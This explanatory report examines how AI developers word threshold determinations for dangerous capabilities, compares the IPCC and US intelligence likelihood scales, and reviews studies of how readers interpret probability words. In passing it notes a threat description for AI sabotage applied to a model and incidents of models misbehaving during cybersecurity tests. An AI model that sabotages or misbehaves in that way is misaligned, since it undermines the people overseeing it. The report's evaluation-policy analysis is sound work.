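# Communicating Confidence in AI Capability Threshold Determinations

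## What a threshold determination says and who acts on it

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer, or a law, requires stronger safeguards or some other action. Developers define their thresholds in advance, usually in a published safety framework, and then test new models against them. Under the 24 February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A separate threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons, and another covers the automation of research and development (R&D), including AI research.

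A threshold determination is the stated judgement that a model does or does not cross one of these thresholds. Developers often have to make it while both answers are still credible. Most of the people who act on it, including company directors, regulators and customers, never see the underlying tests, so they rely almost entirely on its wording.

Thresholds can be based on a model's capabilities, the computing power used to train it, or the risk it poses. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, compared these options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely connected to danger. A limit on risk itself would be the most direct. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a summary from the research centre GovAI, gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of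 damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Such probabilities are hard to estimate reliably, so GovAI's researchers advise companies to use risk limits when setting capability thresholds and then to decide mainly by the capability thresholds. Capability is therefore a stand-in for risk, and the Forum listed how to tell when a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

### Who decides, and why the answer is often uncertain

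The developer makes the decision itself. For Anthropic's periodic risk reports, in-house specialists assess the models and write up their findings, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, receive the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create.

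Outside evaluators mostly supply evidence and leave the threshold determination to the company. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote in a summary of its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5 that it had collected evidence on AI R&D and had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary before METR approved it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund concluded that the company would in effect be "grading its own homework".

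Several problems keep the answer uncertain. Test scores are noisy. After Anthropic updated its version of a virology exam, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring above Claude Mythos 5 (0.59 against 0.56) to below it (0.55 against 0.59), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Models also saturate tests, scoring so well that the test no longer shows the limit of their ability. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 thirty-eight of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper bound on the model's ability. Nobody can safely test whether a model helps to build a real weapon, so testers use proxy tasks. Anthropic now plans to drop one of its own, on slipping dangerous DNA orders past screening, because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work. Threshold wording is vague. Anthropic conceded in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that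 on "a very literal reading" of the CB-2 text, that model and many others already gave weapon-makers significant help, simply by making them more productive. Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full ability. Anthropic (2026) noted in the public history of its policy that some of its 2024 evaluations had left out basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step.

More testing and wider access do not always settle how capable or risky a model is. In explaining its February policy change, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick and easy tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models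 are released before such studies finish. METR's evaluators saw a large amount of confidential material for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure as they grow.

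### Five statements that reports run together

A developer's published determination usually contains up to five different statements. The first is that the model crosses the threshold, which is true or false regardless of what anyone knows. The second is the likelihood, which is how probable it is that the first statement is true. The third is confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are. Two evaluators might both put the likelihood at 30 per cent, one after a large trial and the other on a hunch, and a reader should treat those figures very differently. The fourth is the action the developer is taking in response. The fifth is the risk level, an adjective such as "low" for the harm to expect once the safeguards are in place.

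Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5.1 and the CB-1 threshold has something under each heading.

| Statement | Question it answers | Wording or measure for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Does the model have the described ability? | "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" |
| Likelihood | How probable is it that the model has the ability? | Its capabilities "may cross" the threshold; no figure |
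| Confidence | How good are the evidence and the reasoning? | "difficult to say with full confidence" |
| Action | What is the developer doing? | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, security against theft of the model |
| Risk level | How much harm remains likely after safeguards? | "low, but still not negligible" |

The wording about whether the model crosses the threshold shifts within the document. In the summary, Anthropic judged that the model has the capabilities. In the body, it wrote that earlier, weaker models were "conservatively treated" as having them, and that the same protections would apply. After the test results, it wrote only that the model may cross the threshold. Applying a threshold's safeguards without having determined that the model crosses it is precautionary treatment. This is sensible, but a director who read only the summary would have taken it for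 a finding. Three weeks later, in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that "we treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. Its tests had shown only modest differences between the two models.

The likelihood is the weakest entry in the table, because "may" fits both a 5 per cent chance and a 95 per cent chance. "Difficult to say with full confidence" is no better a guide to probability. It could mean that the evidence is thin, or that it is good and points to a chance somewhat short of certainty. In November, METR (2026) separated likelihood from confidence more successfully, writing that it was uncertain, but thought it unlikely, that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D work. "Unlikely" gives the likelihood and "uncertain" gives the confidence, although without a published likelihood scale readers still have to guess what range of probability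 "unlikely" covers.

Risk level needs the most care because it can be mistaken for an answer to the threshold question. A model can cross a threshold while the risk stays low. In April 2026 Anthropic determined that one of its threat descriptions, for AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out high-stakes sabotage, applied to Mythos Preview, but it rated the overall risk "very low" after considering both the model's abilities and the safeguards. METR, an outside evaluator, drew the same distinction in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

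The risk level can also change when the determination does not. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed this to greater uncertainty after incidents of models misbehaving during cybersecurity tests. The sabotage description applied to its models both before and after the change. Anthropic's confidence had dropped, but readers saw this only as a change of adjective in the risk rating.

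### What the statement has to fix first

A likelihood needs a definite statement to attach to. "The model probably crosses the threshold" has no truth value until the writer has fixed four things:

- The model version. Developers test several snapshots of a model during training. In the Mythos 5.1 system card Anthropic wrote that it had run all the evaluations on the final snapshot, and two pages later that it had used several, including an earlier one with its safety training removed.
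- The date. METR published its summary on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the observations in it date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot.
- The tools and safeguards assumed. The experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for weapons knowledge had web search and research tools. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards, so a sentence that is right about Mythos 5.1 can mislead customers who only have access to Fable 5.1.
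- The exact text of the threshold, with the version of the policy it comes from.

The last item matters because the texts change. In February 2026, a model crossed CB-2 if it could significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, produce novel weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote this in May, and the bar is now much higher. Under the text in force, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could do with the model what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that by Anthropic's own account its models may give relevant threat actors significant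 uplift, yet they do not meet the new threshold.

Anthropic had a decent reason for the change. If the old text, read literally, covered almost any useful model, it was a poor trigger for special safeguards. But the new text made a crossing less likely without any change in a model, so the "does not cross" determinations from April and September rest on different criteria and aren't directly comparable.

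The R&D threshold has also changed. In February, Anthropic's working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a weaker condition because twice the input need not give twice the progress. Under the July text, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research. Anthropic defines doubling as fitting two normal years of progress into one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from computing power and better methods together, a doubled year must bring an 81-fold gain (nine times nine).

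In another case, the determination depends on the threshold's wording. Suppose AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress decline and the overall pace stays level. Anthropic decided in July that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". An evaluator using the February text could reasonably have concluded that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on each of the two rewritten thresholds before the risk analysis, where a careful reader needs them.

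### What each reader needs

A board needs to know how likely it is that the threshold has been crossed, and what the consequences would be if the determination is wrong, early enough to change what the company does. A regulator needs the determination's exact text, the model version, the date and the evidence, so that it can check the determination against the developer's legal reporting duties and compare it with other developers' determinations. A member of the public needs to know, in plain words, whether the model may already have the dangerous capability and, if it does, what safeguards are in place.

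### The move to risk levels in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a yes-or-no determination of whether each model needed the safeguards of a particular "AI Safety Level". The company sorted its tests by whether they could rule a threshold in or out. Ruling a threshold out means determining, to some standard of proof, that the model does not cross it, and that standard was becoming hard to meet. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted in the same note that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Most of its tests in this area had saturated, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that the determination rested mainly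 on a survey of 16 staff.

Two weeks later the company replaced the policy with Version 3.0, which introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after safeguards for each threat, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Version 3.0 also replaced AI R&D-4 with the sabotage description that Anthropic later applied to Mythos Preview. The company called the new description "similar in spirit" and believed it would include several past models. Anthropic's "no" on AI R&D-4 had been strained, but it could easily say "yes" to the new description and then rate the risk very low.

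The February policy still requires Anthropic to discuss, in each Risk Report, whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The Mythos Preview card confirms this but adds that where safeguards keep the risk low, Anthropic may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the question is "less load-bearing". The policy's list of what a Risk Report must contain doesn't include this exception. For a much more capable model released between reports, though, the policy requires only a discussion of how the model changes the earlier analysis. The yes-or-no determination on the R&D threshold also still has a formal consequence. If Anthropic concludes that a model crosses that threshold, it must send any Risk Report that covers the model and has significant redactions to an outside reviewer.

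Good arguments support the change. Williams and Freund note that under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Risk is also closer to what most readers care about, since a threshold verdict alone doesn't cover whether the safeguards work.

Readers now have to infer the likelihood of a crossing from the risk level. One model might have a 2 per cent chance of crossing CB-1 and weak safeguards, while another has a 95 per cent chance and filters that stop nearly every dangerous request. A developer could fairly call the risk from either one "low". If somebody found a reliable way round the filters, that rating would remain roughly accurate for the first model but not for the second. Readers need to know the likelihood of a crossing to tell these cases apart, but under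 Anthropic's practice the discussion of it may be shortest when the low rating depends most on the safeguards.

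## Choosing a likelihood term from a published scale

A developer that wants to state how likely a threshold crossing is can use a published likelihood scale, which ties a few terms to ranges of probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). US intelligence agencies use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets common rules for those agencies. The directive offers two interchangeable sets of terms for its seven ranges.

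| IPCC term | Probability | Directive 203 term (alternative) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain (nearly certain) | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely (highly probable) | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely (probable) | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance (roughly even odds) | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely (improbable) | 20–45% |
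| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely (highly improbable) | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance (remote) | 1–5% |

IPCC authors may also use three terms from an earlier report: "extremely likely" (95 to 100 per cent), "more likely than not" (above 50 per cent) and "extremely unlikely" (0 to 5 per cent).

The IPCC's ranges overlap. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Every IPCC term except the middle one sets a limit on one side only. Directive 203's ranges do not overlap, and each term has a lower and an upper limit. Its "likely" stops at 80 per cent, where "very likely" begins. An analyst who estimates a 3 per cent chance and calls it "unlikely" has misused Directive 203. The same word is correct on the IPCC scale but gives the reader very little information.

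If a developer's assessors put the chance that a model crosses CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, at 63 per cent, the crossing is "likely" under Directive 203 but "about as likely as not" on the main IPCC scale. If one uses the narrowest of the seven IPCC terms that fits each probability, and treats the scales' middle terms as equivalent, the two scales match for only 47 of the 100 percentage points: 5 to 10, 20 to 33, 45 to 55, 66 to 80 and 90 to 95 per cent.

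The word "unlikely" in METR's November judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same problem. A climate scientist would read it as 0 to 33 per cent and might consider the chance negligible. An intelligence analyst would read it as 20 to 45 per cent.

Directive 203 is usually the better fit for near-threshold determinations. Because both answers are still credible, the probability will mostly lie between 5 and 95 per cent, a range the directive divides into five terms, each with a lower and upper limit. The directive is weaker in the middle, where "roughly even chance" is only ten points wide. Assessors who can say no more than "40 to 60 per cent" would need three of its terms, whereas the IPCC's "about as likely as not" covers the whole range. A developer could reasonably choose either scale, provided that it uses the same one in every report.

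### Where the scales came from

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had helped produce it, had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He was startled to learn that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20, as he recounted in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

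*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reprints the table in which Kent assigned a range of percentages to each likelihood term. "Almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take about 6. "Probable" meant 75 give or take 12, "chances about even" 50 give or take 10, "probably not" 30 give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" 7 give or take 5. The ranges left gaps, so a 15 per cent chance, for example, had no term. Kent's colleagues split into "mathematicians", who liked the clarity of numbers, and "poets", who thought numbers gave a false impression of precision.

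The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, went further in January 1976, after senior readers in the Defense Department had complained about phrases such as "it is believed". In selected reports, DIA's analysts began to give a percentage for the probability that a judgement was valid and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material. The agency then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied favoured the percentages, but there was little enthusiasm for the letters. In July DIA adopted percentages for all major judgements in its intelligence notices and dropped the letters. It used percentages until at least August 1977, and probably for another two years in some form.

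Marchio found no definitive explanation in the archives for why DIA's experiments with percentages ended, but he thinks departures were a large part of the reason. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy defense secretary who had pushed for numbers, left in January 1977, and DIA's director, Samuel Wilson, followed seven months later. Few other people seem to have missed the percentages. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found that the experiments had struck no "very responsive chord". DIA's own survey was favourable, but only 17 per cent of readers answered it, and they may have been mostly enthusiasts. Some analysts worried that a percentage made a hunch look more exact than it was. One who had written the notices blamed patchy training and the agency's failure to track how often its judgements turned out to be right. AI developers could easily make the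 same mistake of not tracking their accuracy. Without a record of how a company's earlier estimates fared, nobody can tell whether its "20 per cent" is reliable.

After the intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons, the National Intelligence Council, which produces their joint estimates, began to print a text box explaining its terms. In 2015, Directive 203 made an adapted version of Kent's table compulsory.

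O'Reilly's *Uncertainty* describes how the IPCC moved more slowly toward a shared approach. In the first assessment report, only the working group on physical science used uncertainty language. Two IPCC authors wrote common guidance in 2000 for the third report, but only two of the three working groups adopted it. For the fourth, each group could in effect choose among several approaches. An outside review in 2010 recommended a shared one, and the guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues followed the same year.

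That note is still in use. The sixth assessment kept its likelihood scale, and the IPCC's *Box 1.1, Figure 1*, a diagram of the sixth report's method, cites the 2010 note. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, points out that the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. For the seventh cycle, the IPCC's *EDKS MA background material* (2026), a workshop paper, again cites the 2010 note as the uncertainty guidance. A revision remains possible, since governments have not agreed on a timeline for the next reports. Their sixth consecutive attempt failed in October, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

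Interested parties can also use a published scale to object to wording. In 2021, when governments met to approve a summary of the sixth assessment sentence by sentence, Saudi Arabia's delegation repeatedly objected to words outside the official vocabulary. O'Reilly regards this partly as a way of slowing the meeting down and raising doubts. A developer's lawyers could similarly use a likelihood scale to strike out any plain sentence that lacks an approved term. One defence is the 2010 note's provision that authors may state a finding as fact, with no qualifier, when the evidence is overwhelming. If a model plainly crosses a threshold, the determination should read "the model crosses the threshold".

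### From a judgement to a term

The assessors start with a probability, or a range of probabilities, for a definite statement such as "this version of the model crosses CB-1". They turn that into a published sentence in four steps.

1. Name the scale. One clause is enough, for example "likelihood terms follow Intelligence Community Directive 203". The writer should then keep to one set of the directive's words. ODNI strongly discourages analysts from mixing "unlikely" with "improbable", and those who do must add a disclaimer that the words mean the same probability. Otherwise a reader could easily take the change of word for a change of judgement.
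2. Print the scale beside the statement. O’Reilly notes that the IPCC's stylised language is a barrier for readers who don't know the code, and most directors and journalists won't look up an intelligence directive. There are good models to copy. DIA at one time printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates. The team behind a Canadian climate report did both of these first two steps in one figure, changingclimate.ca's *Figure-1.2*, whose caption names the IPCC's terms as the report's own and explains them.
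3. Pick the narrowest term that contains the assessors' whole range. If they put the chance of a crossing at 8 to 15 per cent, Directive 203's term is "very unlikely". On the IPCC scale the range runs over the 10 per cent line, so the writer has to fall back on "unlikely", which stretches up to 33 per cent.
4. Settle boundary cases by a rule fixed in advance.

The last step needs care because both scales have loose boundaries. Mastrandrea and colleagues call the IPCC's boundaries "fuzzy". Directive 203 lists 20 per cent as both the top of "very unlikely" and the bottom of "unlikely", with no rule for choosing between them. A developer that can choose freely will be tempted to use the milder term. It is safer to use the term for the higher chance of a crossing, and to write down that convention before anyone knows which models it will affect. A range that straddles a boundary, such as 15 to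 30 per cent, needs either both terms or, better, the range itself. Under the IPCC guidance, a stated range is preferable to any of the scale's terms when authors have enough information to give one.

Stating the range also keeps a small change in the estimate from looking like a large one when it crosses a boundary between terms. Suppose the assessors' estimate moves from 19 to 21 per cent between two risk reports. The directive's term changes from "very unlikely" to "unlikely", and a journalist comparing the reports could fairly write that the company now thinks a crossing more probable, although the estimate has barely changed. ODNI expects analysts to note changes of judgement in recurring reports and to explain the new information or reasoning behind them. A developer could do the same by printing the old and new figures together with a sentence explaining the change.

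The writer should apply the likelihood term to crossing the threshold. "The model likely does not cross CB-1" sounds more comforting than "the model is unlikely to cross CB-1", but under Directive 203 both leave a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the model is over the threshold. People also take a 10 per cent chance of dying more seriously than a 90 per cent chance of surviving, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest considering both forms. A threshold determination using both might read: "The model is unlikely to cross CB-1 (about 30 per cent) and likely to fall short of it (about 70 per cent)."

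Sometimes the assessors can't arrive at a probability, and neither scale has a term for that. The IPCC guidance forbids authors to use "about as likely as not" for a lack of knowledge and has them describe the evidence instead. IPCC authors may give a likelihood without stating their confidence only if that confidence is high. A developer that uses the IPCC's terms for a judgement based on thin evidence must therefore say that the evidence is thin, or readers who know the convention will assume that confidence is high.

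The National Intelligence Council's text box, which Marchio reproduces, explained two expressions that also appear in AI reports. The Council used "might" when its analysts could not assess the likelihood, generally because the relevant information was missing or fragmentary. If "may" works the same way, Anthropic's statement that the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the CB-1 threshold means that the company had no estimate to give. The Council reserved "we cannot rule out" for unlikely or remote events whose consequences were serious enough to mention. A developer that cannot rule out a crossing, however, may think one quite probable and only lack the tests to settle it. A director who came from intelligence work could badly misread the developer's sentence, and using a term from the scale would prevent that.

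### Very unlikely and very harmful

The choice of term matters most at the bottom of the scale when the harm would be catastrophic. The reason is that the decision is often made there. Suppose a safeguard costs C, and that if the model does cross the threshold, the safeguard would prevent an expected loss of L. On a simple view that compares expected costs, the safeguard is worthwhile when the probability of a crossing, p, satisfies

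p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

If the loss is 50 times the cost of the safeguard, the break-even probability is 1/50, or 2 per cent. A board told that a crossing is "likely" or "very likely" can tell that the safeguard is worth its cost, since both terms are far above that level. "Very unlikely" on the IPCC scale doesn't settle the decision, because it covers both a 1 per cent chance, which is below break-even, and a 10 per cent chance, which is above it. Directive 203's "very unlikely" starts at 5 per cent, so its whole range is above break-even, but the directive's bottom term, "almost no chance", runs from 1 to 5 per cent and includes probabilities on both sides.

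For a worse catastrophe, where the loss is 1,000 times the cost, the break-even point falls to 0.1 per cent. Directive 203 has no term for this because its scale stops at 1 per cent. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" reaches down to zero, but it covers both 0.9 per cent and 0.01 per cent, which here call for opposite decisions. The formula only explains why the difference between 1 and 10 per cent can change a decision when the difference between 70 and 79 per cent does not. Nobody should read it as a decision rule, and real boards won't have firm numbers for C and L.

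Small probabilities also add up over several models. If a developer releases ten models and each has a 1 per cent chance of crossing a threshold, the chance that at least one crosses it is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the figure is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. These calculations assume that the ten models are independent. Successive versions of one system are not, so the true figures would probably be lower. In either case, the developer could truthfully describe a crossing as "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale in all ten system cards.

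Climate scientists have had trouble with this part of the scale too. The IPCC's fourth assessment left the rapid disintegration of polar ice sheets out of its assessment of sea-level rise, although it noted the exclusion. O'Reilly observes that levees built for the middle of the projected range are very different from levees built for the top of it. The 2010 guidance therefore encourages authors to report on the tails, meaning the improbable ends of the range of outcomes, with numbers where possible. Mastrandrea and colleagues explain that improbable outcomes can matter a great deal if they are large, long-lasting, widespread or irreversible. Crossing a bioweapons threshold could lead to harm of all four kinds.

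When a threshold concerns catastrophic harm and the chance of a crossing is below about 10 per cent, a term from either scale is not enough by itself. The IPCC's finer terms help a little, because "extremely unlikely" caps the probability at 5 per cent, but its range starts at zero, like those of the IPCC's other low terms. Adding a range with both ends stated is better, as in "very unlikely (1 to 3 per cent)".

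The DIA analysts' worry about false precision applies most strongly here, since few assessors can tell a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent chance by judgement alone. Assessors can address this by giving a range as wide as their uncertainty. They can reasonably tell a board "between 0.5 and 5 per cent", so that the directors know the assessors can't narrow the probability to less than a tenfold range, and that it could be as high as one in twenty.

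## Deciding between words and numbers

A likelihood scale defines what the writer means by "very unlikely", but readers may still interpret the phrase differently. Psychologists have tested this with sentences about climate change, intelligence and medical risks. No experiment on AI risk statements appears to have been published by December 2026, so the findings apply to threshold determinations only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for members of the public reading a system card, but looser for directors, who can ask the assessors what they meant.

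### How readers understand likelihood words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC's authors had in mind, plus the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant. One group saw only the words. Another saw the IPCC's table of terms first and could reopen it at any time. Two more groups saw a range printed beside each term, the IPCC's own in one group and a narrower one in the other.

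The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90 per cent, yet a quarter of the volunteers read it as less than 70. Readings were further off at the low end, where the median for "very unlikely" among people who saw no printed ranges was 33 per cent, more than three times the IPCC's ceiling of 10. Their median for "unlikely" was also 33 per cent, so adding "very" made no difference to the median. Having the table to hand barely helped, as only 7.5 per cent of the people who had it gave a range for "very unlikely" inside the IPCC's, compared with 4.6 per cent of those without it.

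The wording of the sentences may explain some of this. The researchers rewrote four of them to get enough negative terms, and several ended up with double negatives, such as the claim that heatwaves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. Anyone who lost track of the negatives would have given a high number for a term that means a low one. But the "very likely" sentences had no double negatives, and the median estimate for them was still 86 per cent, below the IPCC's minimum for the term.

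The pattern extends beyond Americans. In 2014, Budescu, Por and colleagues ran a similar test with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). In every sample, readers took the statements to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC's authors intended (Budescu 2016, reporting to an IPCC meeting on communication).

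This pull towards the middle probably has several causes. A reader who is unsure what "very unlikely" means has far more room to err upwards than downwards. People may also start from 50 per cent and adjust too little. Some people write "50" when they mean that they have no idea.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found signs of this last habit among 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. They used NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60 to 90 per cent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40. Participants saw the scale, in some cases without its percentages, and then read an invented intelligence assessment of whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or, in another version, die). Among those whose assessment used words alone, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or very close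 to 50 per cent. Of these readers, 37 per cent answered within a point of 50, compared with 6 per cent of those who saw only a numerical range. About one in ten answered 50 and gave no spread around it. Mandel and Irwin suspect that such people can't easily translate a likelihood word into a number. But some may have taken the 50 from the scenario, because "half" of the civilians was the nearest thing to a percentage in the word-only assessment, so the true effect is probably smaller than this experiment suggests.

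In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested Directive 203's terms on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and found a weaker pull towards the middle. Readers still interpreted the most extreme terms as less extreme than the directive's definitions. But on average they read "likely" as 73 per cent and "unlikely" as 29, a little further from the middle than the centres of the directive's ranges. In one of the IPCC studies, the corresponding averages were 54 and 44 per cent. Wintle and colleagues think the format of the scales may explain part of the difference. The directive gives both ends of each range, while the IPCC's table had entries such as "< 33%", so readers had to work out the other end themselves.

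When a threshold determination uses words alone, many readers will take the probability to be closer to 50 per cent than the developer meant. If a developer writes that a model is "very unlikely" to cross CB-1 and means 10 per cent, many readers will think the chance is much higher, which is bad for the developer. If it writes "very likely" and means 95 per cent, many will be less worried than they should be, which is bad for the public.

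### Printing the range beside the word

The obvious remedy is to put the numbers where readers can't miss them. Wintle and colleagues compared four ways of presenting eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One group of participants saw only the words, a second could click on a link to the directive's table, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

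The researchers measured understanding by comparing each reader's range with the official one. Someone who thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 per cent shares 10 points (5 to 15) with the directive's range of 5 to 20. The two ranges together span 19 points (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53 per cent. The average overlap was 32 per cent with words alone, 39 with the link, 40 with the hover text and 66 with brackets. Fewer than half the people with a link clicked on it, although the instructions mentioned it. Those who did click reached an overlap of only 44 per cent, perhaps because on average they looked up just two of the eight sentences.

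The multi-country IPCC study had a similar result. According to Wintle and colleagues, readers' interpretations were consistent with the IPCC's meaning 40 per cent of the time when the range was in the sentence and 27 per cent of the time when it was behind a link. Participants opened the link about one time in eight.

A simpler measure is how often a reader's single best estimate falls inside the official range. The table gives this rate for three experiments, including another IPCC study by Budescu's team that Wintle and colleagues cite.

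| Experiment | Word, no key | Word, key elsewhere | Word with range beside it | Range alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu's team, IPCC scale | 21% | 19% | 30% | not tested |
| Wintle and colleagues, Directive 203 | 59% | 64% (link), 65% (hover) | 82% | not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin, NATO scale | not tested | 40% | 69% | 69% |

The levels differ a lot between rows, partly because the scales and sentences differ, so it is safer to compare figures within a row. In each experiment, printing the range beside the word worked clearly better than putting the key elsewhere. The whole scale is still worth printing near the determination, as advised earlier, because it lets a reader check the vocabulary, but it is no substitute for a number in the sentence. Even with the range in front of readers, 18 per cent of their best estimates fell outside it in Wintle and colleagues' best condition.

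Mandel and Irwin's row also suggests that the word adds nothing, since readers who saw only "60% – 90%" understood the probability as well as those who saw "likely" with the same range. A word may even do harm. Mandel and Irwin describe an experiment by Knapp and colleagues in which participants overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment's side effects when told "up to 1 in 10", and did so far more when the word "common" came with the number.

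Readers also respond to how wide the range is. In the 2009 study, Budescu and colleagues found that people who saw narrower printed ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, 11 points wide for "very likely" compared with 23 for those who saw the IPCC's own. A developer should therefore print its assessors' actual range, such as 8 to 15 per cent, and not just the scale's 5 to 20. Printing only the scale's range leaves out information that readers would have used. Mandel and Irwin also warn that readers may think a range that only defines a word shows how uncertain the assessors are about the case at hand.

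Another approach is to fit the scale to its readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from the numbers that people already attach to the words, and Wintle and colleagues did the same with their larger sample. They put the boundary between two terms at the point where people are equally likely to use either one. Dhami and Mandel, in their 2022 review *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, conclude that such scales improve agreement but leave it far from complete. These scales have two further drawbacks for AI developers. A scale that a developer builds for itself can't be compared with anyone else's. Also, because people interpret extreme words as less extreme than intended, a scale based on their interpretations is poorly suited to expressing chances of 1 or 2 per cent,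 where precision matters most for a catastrophic threshold.

### What precision is worth

Numbers are clearer than words, but they are only useful if they carry information. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30 per cent. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, retell the story and test the usual defence of such phrases, that expert judgement is too rough to support more precise estimates.

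They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions covered matters such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

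(q − o)²,

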